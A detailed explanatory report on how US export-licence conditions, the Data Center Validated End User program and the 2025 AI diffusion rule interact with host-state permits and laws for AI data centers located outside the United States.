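# US export-licence conditions and host-state conditions on foreign AI data centers

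## How US export licences and host-state rules each reach a data center

An AI data center is a building that holds thousands of specialized chips, with the power supply and cooling they need, where companies train AI models or run them for customers. When it is outside the United States, two governments usually have authority over it. The host state, the country where it is located, regulates its land, electricity and business operations. The United States decides whether the chips may go there, because American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the suitable chips, and US export law continues to apply to them abroad.

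The American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. For some goods and destinations, a company needs an export licence, which is permission from BIS to ship. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, such as security measures at the site, checks on customers and regular reports. A host state can also set conditions for building, supplying or running the same data center. These may fill gaps in the American conditions, repeat them or contradict them. Operators need to know which, and so does any group of allied governments considering safety requirements for large data centers on its territory. Such a group would gain little from a requirement that the US already enforces, at least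 while that enforcement continues, and could lose access to the AI chips if its requirement contradicted an American one.

### Why US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can apply to hardware that never enters the United States. Nvidia designed the H100 chip in California, for example, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes it in Taiwan. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds the chip into a server and ships the server directly to a data center in Malaysia, the hardware is still subject to the EAR.

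The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines the scope of the Export Administration Regulations. Anything physically in the United States is subject to the regulations, including goods passing through, and so is anything of US origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made product is also subject to them if controlled US parts make up more than a certain percentage of its value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent if the product is going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. For some sensitive items, any share is enough.

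For a chip fabricated in Taiwan, the bureau relies on its foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, counts more than a dozen of these rules. The one for AI hardware has a product test and a destination test. To meet the product test, an item must fall into one of the controlled categories described below and satisfy one of two production conditions. It can be the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as chip design software. Or it can come from a foreign plant where the plant itself, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing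 equipment, so one such machine on the line is enough. Because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, the product test covers practically every advanced AI chip, whoever designed it.

The destination test hardly narrows this, because an item meets it when the company knows the item is going anywhere in the world. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which had set limits country by country, but it kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

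If a chip is subject to the EAR, the regulations cover its export, reexport and in-country transfer, but only some of these require a licence, depending on the chip and the place. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. The server that went from Taiwan to Malaysia was therefore a reexport, even though nobody had exported it from the United States. If the Malaysian operator sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Putting it to a different end use is also an in-country transfer, even if the server stays where it is. The regulations treat a shipment sent through a third country as going to its final destination.

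BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that cloud computing, or renting out a chip's computing power over a network, is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that exclusion for large amounts of computing sold to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

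General Prohibition 10 of the EAR also forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur. Morgan Lewis observes that almost any step in the life of a data center's chip could fall under this prohibition. It can therefore apply to a lender or a maintenance contractor that has never shipped anything abroad.

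### Which chips and which countries

The EAR sort goods by Export Control Classification Number. The two numbers that matter most for AI are 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain those chips. An H100 is a 3A090 item, and the server that holds it is normally a 4A090 item. A few related entries ending in ".z" cover products that reach the same level of performance but are already listed for another reason, such as encryption. BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

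The main yardstick for 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. TPP is therefore the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of each operation. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them.

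Nvidia gives the H100, in its most powerful version, a speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed and the result is practically the same, which is the point of multiplying by bit length: a chip gains nothing under the formula by doing more operations on shorter numbers. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for 8-bit work, but it assumes a technique that skips zeros in the data, and the formula leaves that out.

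A chip falls into the top category, 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. BIS added the density test so that designers could not avoid the control by splitting one large chip into several small, fast ones. The remote-access control of November 2026 applies above a combined TPP of 12 million across chips, which is roughly 758 H100s.

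Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends largely on its destination. BIS lists countries by group in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. D:1 covers national security concerns and includes Vietnam, while D:4 covers missile technology concerns and includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Israel and Taiwan appear in both A and D groups, so the letters do not simply separate friends from foes. Membership also changes. The United Arab Emirates was in D:4 for years but is now in the A table and no longer in the D table.

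According to Morrison Foerster, shipments of advanced AI chips to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have needed a licence since November 19, 2026, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance of May 31 that companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau need a licence wherever they operate. An Nvidia server bound for a British firm in London is therefore fully subject to the EAR but normally needs no licence, so it carries no licence conditions, while the same server bound for a Malaysian firm in Johor needs a licence, which may come with many conditions.

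### How a licence binds the recipient

The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with the departments of Defense, Energy and State. Any of these departments can recommend approval with conditions. BIS's *Part 750*, which governs the process, allows 90 days for a decision. The count excludes, among other things, time that the applicant agrees to spend negotiating conditions, time spent checking the recipient, and time spent seeking a promise from the host government about how the goods will be used.

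The resulting licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and value. It usually lasts four years, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant a longer term for a multi-year project. According to BIS's answers to questions about standard conditions, the licence does not authorize resale or access by nationals of an embargoed country, for example, unless the application specifically requested it.

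For a data center in Johor, the licensee is usually the exporter, which answers for all the licence terms except those directed at someone else. The exporter must pass the conditions on in writing to the parties they concern and, where the licence requires it, collect a written acknowledgement. The recipient then has its own duty under the EAR, to which its chips remain subject, and very likely a second one under its purchase contract. It also has a commercial reason to comply, because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and a breach could put its access to the next generation of chips at risk.

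China provides an example of such conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China to case-by-case review in January 2026. According to Morgan Lewis, approval depends, among other things, on the recipient screening its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. The exporter must in effect ensure that a foreign company polices customers who may never have dealt with an American.

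Under Part 750, exporters and foreign recipients no longer have to follow licence conditions once the goods could go to the same place without a licence or under a licence exception. If BIS stopped requiring a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, the conditions on chips already in Johor would end, though the chips would stay subject to the EAR. A host government that had relied on those conditions to keep its data centers secure would then have to rely on its own law alone.

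A host government can help or hurt a licence application, though the US government makes the decision. BIS can send officials to check a recipient before it decides, and if the host government prevents the check, the bureau takes that into account. If BIS asks for a government's assurance about end use and none is obtained, it can reject the application. Part 734 requires American officials abroad to act consistently with host law, but only "to the extent possible".

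### What the host state controls

A host state's powers come from its territory, and most of them aren't specific to chips. Planning and grid permits come first, because a data center needs a site and a power connection. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to consider, among other things, whether a data center applicant could generate its own electricity. Investment screening lets a government examine prospective investors. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, for example, requires buyers of certain data infrastructure businesses to obtain clearance before closing the deal. Customs permits control hardware at the border and can closely resemble the American rules. In July 2025, for instance, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send advanced US chips on to other countries.

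Other laws apply once the machines are running. The European Union's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires data center operators to manage security risks and to give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. A host can also use data protection law to restrict where personal information goes, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does by limiting transfers out of the Union. The newest of these laws deal with AI itself. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing.

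The host state's laws apply to different people. Planning law binds the builder, customs law binds the shipper, and AI law mostly binds the company that develops or offers the model, which may be a tenant of the data center or a customer on another continent. A US licence applies to the chip and to whoever holds or uses it. If the chip moves to another country, the US rules still apply to it, but the first host's rules on running a data center no longer do. The host's broader authority may be more useful for safety conditions than it appears, because a government with authority over buildings, electricity and businesses can regulate a data center that needs no US licence.

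### When both sets of rules apply

An operator needs both US and host-state permission. Under Part 734, complying with the EAR does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign law, or vice versa.

A host state can add to the US conditions on a data center but cannot lift them. An operator that wants to obey both sets of rules can run the data center only in ways that both allow. If a US licence condition requires it to keep access records for one year and the host requires two, it has to keep them for two. A new host condition can narrow the operator's options, and repealing one can widen them only within the limits of US rules.

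A foreign control can take the place of an American one if the American rule provides for it, as a rule on chipmaking equipment does. BIS normally claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made equipment bound for advanced chip production, however small its American content. It drops this claim if the country that first exported the equipment has put it on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The direct product rule for AI chips contains no such clause.

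A host-state condition can complement, duplicate or override a US licence condition, or be overridden by it. The two complement each other when one covers what the other leaves out, as when a host limits a data center's strain on the local grid, which export licences barely address. They duplicate each other when both require the same thing, such as screening customers. Duplication adds paperwork for the operator, but it provides some backup because licence conditions can lapse. One condition overrides the other when it prevents the other from achieving its purpose. A single host law can do more than one of these, so it has to be compared with the licence term by term. For example, its screening duty may duplicate the US one while its limits on sharing the results interfere with US reporting requirements.

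Override can be legal or practical. Legal override requires contradictory duties, so that U and H do not overlap. If a licence obliged an operator to give BIS the names of individual users, and the host's data protection law forbade sending them abroad, the operator could not comply with both. Neither law would cancel the other. Which duty the operator broke would depend on the penalties, where it keeps its staff and assets, and whether one of the governments grants an exemption. Direct contradictions may be rarer than lesser conflicts, because lawyers look for wording that avoids them. Morgan Lewis mentions Chinese customers who may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that each side promise the other accurate information without endorsing any country's laws, but admits that this creates its own uncertainty.

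Even when an operator could obey both laws, either government can override the other in practice by withholding something the operator needs. Washington can refuse or revoke a licence, and can order goods already at sea to be unloaded or returned. A host can refuse the building permit or the power connection. American leverage is greatest before delivery. Revoking a licence once the chips are running clearly stops further shipments, but its effect on installed hardware is less clear. In its guidance of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told bona fide data center operators that they need not stop using their chips because of that guidance "until further notice". The wording suggests BIS believes it could demand more. The host can cut off the electricity at any time, subject to its own courts and to whatever it has promised investors. Its bargaining position probably improves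 once the money has been invested, although chips age quickly and the operator will soon need Washington's permission for new ones.

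## The US program of pre-approved foreign data centers

A large data center receives its chips in many shipments, often over several years. Under ordinary export licences, its suppliers may have to apply again whenever the quantity, chip model or parties change. In October 2024, BIS created an alternative called Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU) authorization. BIS would examine the data center once, and exporters could then supply it without a licence for each shipment. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) set out in detail the information BIS required before approving a foreign data center, and gave the host government a part in the approval.

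BIS built the program on an older one, under which it had pre-approved certain companies in China and India to receive listed goods since 2007. These companies included chipmakers and a maker of aircraft parts. The 2024 rule renamed the older program General VEU and added a version for data centers.

### Who could apply

A data center could qualify in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5. In late 2024 these were mainly countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. A data center in Britain or Malaysia did not need the status, because most shipments there needed no licence then.

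Either the operator or an exporter acting for it could apply for approval. A refusal created no new licence requirement and did not bar the operator from receiving chips under ordinary licences, so applying carried little legal risk. An approval covered AI chips and nearly everything else on the US control list that the data center needed and that required a licence. The exceptions were certain military items and goods that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

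The operator had to use the goods at its "own facility". For the older program, BIS also accepted a facility the company effectively controlled, but the data center provisions lack that wording. Read literally, they might have excluded a cloud company that keeps its servers in a rented hall. BIS did not explain the difference.

### What the application had to disclose

The applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces. It also had to report business with organizations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements.

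BIS also asked for a list of current and potential customers, "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". It did not specify whose law could prohibit disclosure, but the phrase presumably includes the host state's. If so, the US rule allowed a host's data protection or banking law to limit this requirement, and an operator barred from naming its customers could still apply.

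Applicants had to answer the security questions separately for each site. They had to describe physical protection, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to its systems. They also had to submit plans for cybersecurity, activity logging, staff security and incident response. Cloud providers had to explain how they verified their tenants' identities and controlled their access.

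The applicant had to justify the controlled items it wanted and state how much computing power each use required. For instance, an operator that wanted 10,000 chips to run a customer-service chatbot would have had to explain why the chatbot needed so many.

The applicant also needed a plan to keep Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors out of the data center and its supply chain. An operator that installed Chinese network equipment would have put its application at risk, even if the host government accepted or subsidized that equipment. BIS treated the applicant's answers as continuing representations, so the operator had to report any material change promptly, even after approval.

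### Approval and the duties that followed

The End-User Review Committee, which decides on applications, is chaired by the Department of Commerce and includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy. It can also include other agencies. Under the procedures in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to grant the status but can remove it by majority vote. It has 30 days to decide once all the agencies have the complete application, compared with 90 days for an ordinary licence. The 30 days exclude time spent waiting for further information, which could have been considerable for an application of this size.

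BIS would list the permitted items and any conditions in an approval letter, and it intended to fit the conditions to the risks of each case. Its examples of conditions included refusing access to people who worked for countries of concern and not selling those countries computing power above a set threshold. BIS was therefore prepared to restrict remote customers of approved data centers two years before its general rule on remote access.

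Every six months, the operator had to report:

- its inventory of controlled items
- when each delivery arrived and who received it
- how it was using its computing power
- its current customers and what they used the data center for

The reporting duty did not repeat the exception for legal prohibitions. The operator had to include these details only "as appropriate", and BIS did not define that phrase. An operator in a country with strict confidentiality laws could have been approved without naming its customers and then faced the same problem six months later. The approval letter could have settled this in advance, and a careful operator would have asked for that.

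The operator also had to keep records and let BIS review them on request, including at the site. It could move chips between its own approved locations within the country, but it needed separate permission to transfer them to another company. This requirement could have conflicted with a host state's insolvency law, for example. If a local court had ordered the sale of a bankrupt operator's servers to a domestic rival, US law would have barred the rival from taking them without US government approval.

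### What BIS expected of the host government

BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that the committee would consider whether the host country had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. An interested operator's national government would "need to engage" the Commerce and State departments to provide these assurances. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, therefore reported that the host would have to give them.

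The regulation itself does not mention an assurance from the host government. Section 748.15, the part with legal force, only requires the committee to consider the state of the host's export controls and its support for multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their lists. The omission probably mattered little in practice. Approval was discretionary and needed a unanimous vote, so any one of the departments could have insisted on an assurance. A host government could then have blocked the status by declining to give one, although it had no power to grant the status itself.

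BIS did not explain what "safe and secure" meant, whether the assurance had to be legally binding, or what would happen if the host broke it. It is also unclear which government had to give the assurance when a data center's owner came from a third country, because BIS referred to the "host country" in one sentence and the operator's "national government" in the next.

Each applicant had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials, and BIS gave a commitment to "ensure" such inspections as an example of a possible condition. A company can let officials into its own facilities, but it cannot admit them to the country or authorize them to conduct an official inspection there. The rule did not require the host state's consent to visits, although BIS could have sought it as part of the assurances.

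The rule also had no provision for a host state that refused entry to inspectors. The review would then presumably not have taken place, and the operator would have failed to keep a commitment through no fault of its own, which the rule did not excuse. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the status in whole or in part, and it might well have done so if it had no other way to verify the operator's reports. The data center would then likely have lost its easy access to new chips.

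### Whether a host's own inspections could have counted

A host that did not want American inspectors might have offered its own instead, and some of the rule's wording would have helped it. The committee could consider "a range of information", and its list of factors was explicitly not exhaustive. The application form listed third-party monitoring as an example of a security measure. In the introduction, BIS referred to compliance with standards from NIST, the US standards institute, but the form required only a "cybersecurity plan", so an applicant could have submitted a host government's certificate to support its plan. A host that regularly inspected its data centers would also have had a firmer basis for its assurance to the US government.

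The rule did not allow a host-state inspection to replace an American one. The applicant had to accept reviews by US government officials, and the operator had to open its records whenever BIS asked. BIS included no procedure for recognizing foreign inspectors.

The usefulness of an inspection would also have depended on what it covered. A host's inspectors could count servers, test locks and compare access logs with the operator's reports. BIS would probably have found this useful, because it had to check the same things from a distance. The inspectors would have been less able to tell whether a customer was secretly buying computing power for a Chinese military institute, which may take intelligence that the host does not have. An inspection that dealt only with fire safety, or with the behaviour of AI models, would have helped the committee answer almost none of its questions.

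Host inspections could have supported an application, but this is an inference from the text, since no operator is known to have tried it.

### Whether BIS approved any data center, and what remains of the program

BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications, but there is no clear evidence that it approved any. The list of validated end users published with the rule contained only companies under the older program, as expected on the first day. Any later approval should appear in the Federal Register, because the rule allowed shipments only to end users on that list and BIS publishes changes to the list there. An unnoticed approval is possible but unlikely.

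In January 2025, three and a half months after the program began, the AI diffusion rule divided its pre-approved status into universal and national versions. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but it left the text in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury observed that this left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* shows that the application requirements were still in the regulations in June 2026.

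It is unclear whether the original data center program survived the November 2026 rescission of the AI diffusion rule. In the summary of its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rescission as covering the regulatory changes that the AI diffusion rule had made. The program was older than that rule, so on this description BIS would have removed the 2025 additions and restored the 2024 version. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports instead that BIS removed the Data Center VEU framework from section 748.15, which suggests that it deleted the whole program. But he presents the framework as part of the 2025 rule and does not mention its earlier history, so he may mean only the 2025 version.

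Whether the 2024 version of the program is back in force matters most in Malaysia and the four other countries to which BIS extended its licence requirement in the same rule. If it is, it now covers data centers there, and their governments could be asked for assurances. If BIS deleted it, operators without a US headquarters will generally need ordinary licences.

### The chipmakers that lost the same status

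The older program offers better evidence of how long such a status lasts. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips at plants in Xi'an and Wuxi in China. Both plants had been on the list since 2013. By October 2024, their approvals covered almost any item under US jurisdiction that they needed to make memory chips, except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest chip features. BIS had told companies on an older page about the program, *Validated End-User Program*, that they would have "more certainty and reliability" about receiving the goods.

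BIS withdrew both approvals in September 2025, as well as the approval for a plant in Dalian listed under Intel's name. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) gives December 31 as the effective date, which left the companies about four months to prepare. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company also has a plant in China, but it was not on the published list of October 2024 and its plant was not among the three removed, so those documents do not show what permission it had.

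Individual licences replaced the status. BIS expected about 1,000 more applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 495 hours in total, or about half an hour per application. The estimate leaves out the wait for a decision and the risk of refusal, which probably matter more to a factory.

The comparison with data centers is imperfect because the plants were in China, the main target of US chip controls, and the 2024 rule excluded data centers there. An operator in a friendlier country might have kept its approval for longer. But its legal protection would have been no stronger, because the same clause made both kinds of status revocable with no minimum notice period. South Korea's two largest chipmakers lost their status despite the country's alliance with the United States. The 2024 rule also did not specify what a data center operator would have to do with its installed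 chips if it lost its status.

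## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a US licence for advanced AI chips going to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, also limited how much computing power most countries could import and reworked the pre-approval program for data centers. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its effects on host states have to be inferred from its text.

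### Three groups of countries

BIS first required a licence worldwide for chips in the top category, 3A090.a, which includes the H100, and for computers containing them. It did so because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where such sales needed no licence. It then relaxed the requirement more for some countries than for others, and lawyers and journalists called the resulting groups tiers.

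The first group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). BIS wrote that these governments had taken measures to prevent diversion, and that companies there could be expected to use AI in ways that served interests shared with Washington. A buyer located and headquartered in the group could receive chips without a licence once it signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass them to companies from outside the group.

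The remaining 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria, Greece and Portugal, fell into the second group with India, Israel, Switzerland and most of the world. BIS did not explain why it left individual countries out of the first group. The division would have restricted business within the EU's single market. An operator in Frankfurt could have bought H100s freely, but it would have needed BIS's permission to sell them to a company in Warsaw, or to rent that company enough of them to train a frontier model.

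A Polish company with its own data center in Frankfurt would have needed a licence, because the exception depended on the location of the company's headquarters as well as that of the data center. The text was unclear about how BIS would treat the application. Under one paragraph, there was a presumption of approval because the chips were going to Germany, but under another, a country limit applied because the company had its headquarters in Poland.

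The third group was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these, including China, Russia, Haiti and Zimbabwe. BIS kept its existing policy of normally refusing licences for this group, including for their companies' subsidiaries abroad.

### The limits in H100 equivalents

For each country in the second group, BIS would normally approve licences until the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025 reached a combined TPP of 790 million. It would then refuse further applications until the end of 2027. With an H100 at 15,832 TPP, the limit comes to

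790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The limit was the same for every country regardless of size, so India and Malta could each have had about 50,000 chips. A newer chip with twice the performance would have counted as two. Chips that had failed or left the country would no longer have counted, so their owners could have replaced them.

A separate exception for small orders let any buyer outside the third group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and all companies under one ultimate parent shared a single allowance. These chips did not count towards the country limit (Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). Thirty unrelated companies could have brought about 51,000 H100s into a country in one year without using any of its allocation.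 The limit would therefore have been looser for a country with many medium-sized buyers than for one planning a single large site.

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country in the second group, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country after an arrangement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
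| One company with national VEU status in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 |

### The control on model weights

BIS also introduced its first control on AI models themselves. It created a new control number, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and can more easily remove the safeguards its developer added.

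The control covered only weights that the developer had not published, and it exempted any model less capable than the best published one. It did not restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet. But it applied to weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips, so a French developer that trained a large enough model in France could have needed US permission to send it to another country. Companies headquartered in the first group could store such weights almost anywhere outside the third, if the facility met US security standards. BIS would normally refuse other companies a licence.

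The country limit was meant to allow "any AI models short of the frontier". The arithmetic suggests that it was less strict than that. At 16 bits, an H100 has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of the peak. If a country put its whole allocation into one cluster, 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (49,900 × 0.4 × 989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.1 million seconds

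or just under two months. With the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order exception, the same run would take almost five years. BIS could have forbidden such training through conditions on individual licences, and a country's chips would probably have gone to many buyers anyway. The country limit alone, however, would not have kept a determined government below the threshold that BIS had chosen for dangerous models.

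### Universal and national VEU status

To exceed these quantities in a second-group country, an operator needed one of two new kinds of validated end-user status. Companies headquartered in the first group could apply for universal status, which would let them build data centers anywhere outside the third group under a single approval. They had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new site.

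Universal status restricted where a company could put its computing power:

- no more than 25 percent outside the first group
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it
- for companies headquartered in the United States, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

The 25 and 7 percent limits also applied to American companies, because BIS had put the United States on its list of favored countries. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in second-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use the full allowance. To place more than 70,000 in Malaysia, it would have had to expand elsewhere first.

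National status was open to companies from any country outside the third group, but it covered only one country at a time. Its limit rose each quarter until 2027, from about 40,000 H100s to about 320,000. BIS set these limits to keep each company roughly a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips for companies with either status did not count against the host country's limit. A country with three nationally approved companies could have had nearly a million H100s by 2027, plus its own 50,000. The country limit mainly restricted buyers without approval, and BIS intended it partly to encourage them to meet the security standards.

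### The security standards

Applicants to the 2024 program mostly had to describe their security, but the diffusion rule required data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An independent assessor recognized by the American FedRAMP office had to confirm this every year, so a certificate from the host state's own cybersecurity agency would not have been enough.

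BIS prohibited windows in the server core and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. They also had to end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips and network equipment. Companies seeking national status had to explain how they would show that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to reach nearby secure servers, since a signal from a distant chip would take longer to arrive.

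Further rules protected model weights against theft over the network. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes per second, so the restriction would have covered almost every useful connection.

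The operator also had to ensure that nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or the repression of democracy. Unless BIS agreed, the operator could not train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold at a site outside the first group, or rent out computing power for such training to a company from outside that group.

BIS gave operators until January 2026 to meet the baseline, cybersecurity and personnel standards. As under the 2024 program, they had to send reports every six months and accept American audits, but only companies with national status had to list their customers.

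### What host governments had to promise

A government in the second group could have its country's limit raised by up to 100 percent, to about 99,800 H100s, if it gave assurances to the U.S. government. The regulation required a commitment to protect the chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated more specifically that signatories would align their export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. The regulation's terms for an increase do not mention clean energy. Because BIS published no model agreement, much would have depended on negotiations with the departments of State and Commerce.

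Under these terms, a host country gained nothing by setting its own AI safety conditions. The closest wording is in the White House document, which describes the arrangements as cultivating "shared values regarding the development, deployment, and use of AI". A host could have cited that phrase in negotiations, but the regulation attached no extra chips to it. AI safety law was also not among the criteria for the first group. A country with strict export controls might have doubled its limit of 50,000 H100s even if it had no AI law, but strict testing requirements for AI models would not have raised the limit for a country with weak export controls.

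National VEU status also involved the host government, although the rule was inconsistent about how. One provision allowed BIS to seek assurances before it approved a company, while the guidelines made a company eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the status. A host government could therefore have threatened to end its arrangement, but its own companies would have been the first to suffer.

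Universal status did not require assurances from the host government. An American cloud company could have qualified to build in Thailand without any Thai promise to Washington, though it would still have needed Thai permits. This left host governments in a weaker position than under the 2024 program, in which BIS had expected an operator's national government to be involved in every approval.

No government appears to have obtained the higher limit. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of countries with approved assurances was still blank in late July 2025. The blank list is weak evidence of whether governments would have signed, because they lost most of their reason to sign when BIS dropped enforcement in May.

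### Objections and replies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on the day BIS released the rule. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had a practical argument for treating member states differently, because companies can move most dual-use goods within the EU without a licence and a chip sold to Germany could easily end up elsewhere. But this also makes the division hard to defend, since it is not obvious why BIS trusted Germany's controls despite the country's open borders with Poland and Austria, yet distrusted Polish and Austrian controls.

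Nvidia complained that the rule would control hardware already common in gaming computers. The complaint was weaker than it sounded because BIS had extended an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers to every country outside the third group. Oracle, which operates data centers in many countries, warned shortly before publication that the rule would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar argument in February 2025, but wanted to remove the quantity limits and keep the security standards. Microsoft was well placed to meet those standards. Smith's position suggests that the largest operators objected more to limits on their growth than to American conditions on their sites.

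National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan defended the rule in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that it kept the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while still spreading American AI around the world. In response to the warning about Chinese competition, Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the research institute RAND, argued that China's chipmakers could not yet produce enough to replace American suppliers abroad. His argument would have weakened over the life of the rule, at a rate that depended on how quickly Chinese production grew.

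The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 public comments by mid-May.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, had told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS objected that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. BIS promised a simpler replacement.

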